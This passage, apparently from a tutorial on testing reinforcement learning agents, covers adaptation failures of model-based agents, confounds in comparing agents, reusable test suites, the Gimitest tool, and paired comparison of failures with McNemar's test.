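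The agents failed because of the stored experience they used to train their models. When Wan and colleagues kept the old experience, DreamerV2's model still predicted too high a reward at T1. When they cleared it, the model learned the new reward at T1 but forgot the rewards everywhere else. PlaNet had similar problems.

*Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023) proposes a remedy: discarding old experience only in the region where the agent is gathering new experience. It reports that PlaNet and DreamerV2 both came close to the best possible return with this change. *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) reports that the regular versions of PlaNet and Dreamer failed again, and proposes splitting the model into parts to fix this.

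Poor adaptation doesn't prove that an agent is model-free. PlaNet and DreamerV2 have learned models, but they failed to adapt until researchers changed how the agents store experience. Average return can also be misleading. In a grid experiment by Wan and colleagues, Sarsa didn't adapt at all and kept going to T1, where it collected the reduced reward of 1. It still scored higher than two model-based methods, which mostly moved back and forth and earned nothing.

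Success is better evidence that an agent uses something like a model, but it isn't proof, because very different internal processes can produce similar behaviour, as Van Seijen and colleagues note. The test also requires control over training, so a tester can't use it on an agent that no longer learns.

### What else differs between two agents

Even when two agents face the same task, several other differences can produce different failures:

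| Difference | How it can distort the comparison | Possible control |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | one agent has seen more of the situations in the test | give both the same number of steps and the same starting distribution |
| Skill | a weaker agent fails more often whatever its type | also compare versions with similar average returns |
| Observations | memory or an extra sensor helps one agent | give both the same inputs and, if possible, memory |
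| Compute per action | a planner with a larger search budget may avoid more failures | test several budgets and report the time per action |
| Failure definition | a reward threshold may count a slow success as a failure | apply the same oracle, chosen before the tests |
| Choice of tests | a fuzzer guided by one agent finds that agent's weaknesses | choose tests without using either agent, or search equally for both |

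Testers can't always match agents on both training steps and skill, because the difference in skill can change as training continues. In the 2019 benchmark, model-free and model-based methods were almost evenly matched after 200,000 training steps. After a million steps, SAC had an average return of 6,096 in HalfCheetah, while the best method with a learned model averaged 4,513.

Agents trained for the same number of steps can also need very different amounts of computing time. PPO completed 200,000 steps in HalfCheetah in about two and a half minutes, while MB-MPO took over 17 hours on somewhat more processors. A tester who matched the agents by computing time would therefore give PPO hundreds of times as much experience as MB-MPO. Testers can reasonably match agents by either steps or computing time, but they should report which they used.

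### Reusing tests on many agents

Fuzzers usually tailor their tests to one agent. Betten, Mazouni and colleagues (2025), in *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning*, instead select tests that are difficult for many agents. Each test consists of a game state and a key that fixes later random events. They run every candidate test on a set of m trained policies and calculate

difficulty = (number of policies that fail) / m,

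or zero if all of them fail. A test with a positive score is known to be feasible because at least one policy passed it. With 15 policies, the highest possible score is 14/15.

To keep the tests varied, the selection method sorts them into a grid by how differently the policies behave and how confident the policies are in their actions. It keeps only the most difficult test in each cell. Measuring confidence requires the policies' action probabilities, so selecting the tests is not strictly black-box, although running them on a new agent can be.

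Betten and colleagues trained more than 100 PPO policies on each of four simplified Atari games. A policy failed a test if the game ended within ten steps of the test's starting state. They also ran 20 other policies on tests that a single policy had failed. The other policies failed about 88% of these tests in Space Invaders, but only about 25% in Breakout. Agents trained with the same algorithm can therefore share most of their weaknesses in one game but only a minority in another.

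The grid also made the test suites fairer to individual policies. When Betten and colleagues chose the 2,500 hardest tests in Asterix, one of the 20 policies accounted for 91% of all passes. With the grid, passes were spread almost evenly across the policies.

These suites need changes before we can use them to compare agent types. If all the policies used to select the tests were trained with PPO, the suite will contain many situations that are hard for PPO, which gives a planner an advantage. It will also leave out any task that only a planner could solve, because all the PPO policies fail it. Selecting the tests with equal numbers of each agent type would reduce these biases.

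The tests also start in the middle of a game, so a Dreamer agent could fail just because it would have an empty memory and only ten steps to survive.

*Gimitest* is an open-source tool for running the same tests on different agents. It wraps an environment's standard "reset" function, which starts an episode, and "step" function, which carries out an action. A tester writes changes such as higher gravity or noisy observations once and can use them with any policy that acts in that environment. Gimitest also logs the episodes and supports environments with several agents.

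The tool wraps only the environment, so the tester still has to clear the agent's memory and fix its search budget. Some planners use a copy of the simulator as their model. If the tester raises gravity in both the test environment and the copy, the planner has an accurate model of the change, while a model-free agent receives no such model. The tester should decide in advance whether to include the change in the planner's model.

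### A paired comparison

Suppose a tester draws 2,000 feasible configurations at random and runs both agents on each one. Agent A fails 40 times (2%), agent B fails 30 times (1.5%), and they fail together on 20 configurations:

| | B succeeds | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A succeeds | 1,950 | 10 |
| A fails | 20 | 20 |

Only the 30 configurations on which exactly one agent fails can show which agent is better. If the agents were equally reliable, each would account for about half of these. McNemar's test compares the actual split, 20 to 10, with an even one:

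(20 − 10)² / (20 + 10) = 3.33,

which gives a p-value of about 0.07. An exact calculation gives about 0.10, so the evidence that B is more reliable is weak. If the tester ran 4,000 configurations and all the counts doubled, the statistic would be 6.67 and the p-value about 0.01.

Treating the results as two separate samples would give a p-value of about 0.23. The paired test provides stronger evidence here because some configurations are hard for both agents, and pairing removes this shared difficulty from the comparison.

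The overlap is the number of shared failures divided by the number of configurations on which at least one agent fails, here 20/50 = 40%. If the failures were unrelated, the agents would share only about 0.6 failures on average (2,000 × 0.02 × 0.015). The same failure rates could also occur with very different overlaps:

| Shared failures | Only A fails | Only B fails | Overlap | McNemar's p-value |
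|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 30 | 0% | 0.23 |
| 20 | 20 | 10 | 40% | 0.07 |
| 30 | 10 | 0 | 75% | 0.002 |

Failure rates alone can't show how many failures agents A and B share. If they share none, they have separate weaknesses, and tests built from A's failures would find none of B's. If they share 30, B fails only where A does too, so a developer could replace A with B without adding any failures in these tests.

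An overlap of 40% doesn't show that the agents fail for the same reason. Both might crash at the same bend, one because it misjudged its speed and the other because its search was too short. Infeasible tasks that the tester didn't remove also inflate the overlap, since both agents fail on them. If 10 of the 20 shared failures were infeasible, the overlap on feasible tasks would be 10/40, or 25%. McNemar's statistic would stay the same, because shared failures aren't part of its formula.

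Randomness can make two agents' failures look less alike than they are. Suppose two identical agents each fail half the time on the same 40 configurations and never elsewhere. If each agent runs once per configuration, each would typically fail on 20 of them. Both would fail on only 10 of the 30 configurations where at least one failed, an overlap of 33%. The tester should therefore run each configuration several times and compare how often each agent fails on it.

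McNemar's test compares only these two trained agents, not their types. To compare the types, the tester could train five agents of each type and measure how much the failures overlap in every pair, with ten pairs within each type and 25 across types. If failures overlap less between agents of different types than between agents of the same type, despite similar failure rates, the type probably affects where agents fail. If the overlaps are about the same, the differences between A and B may come only from randomness in training.
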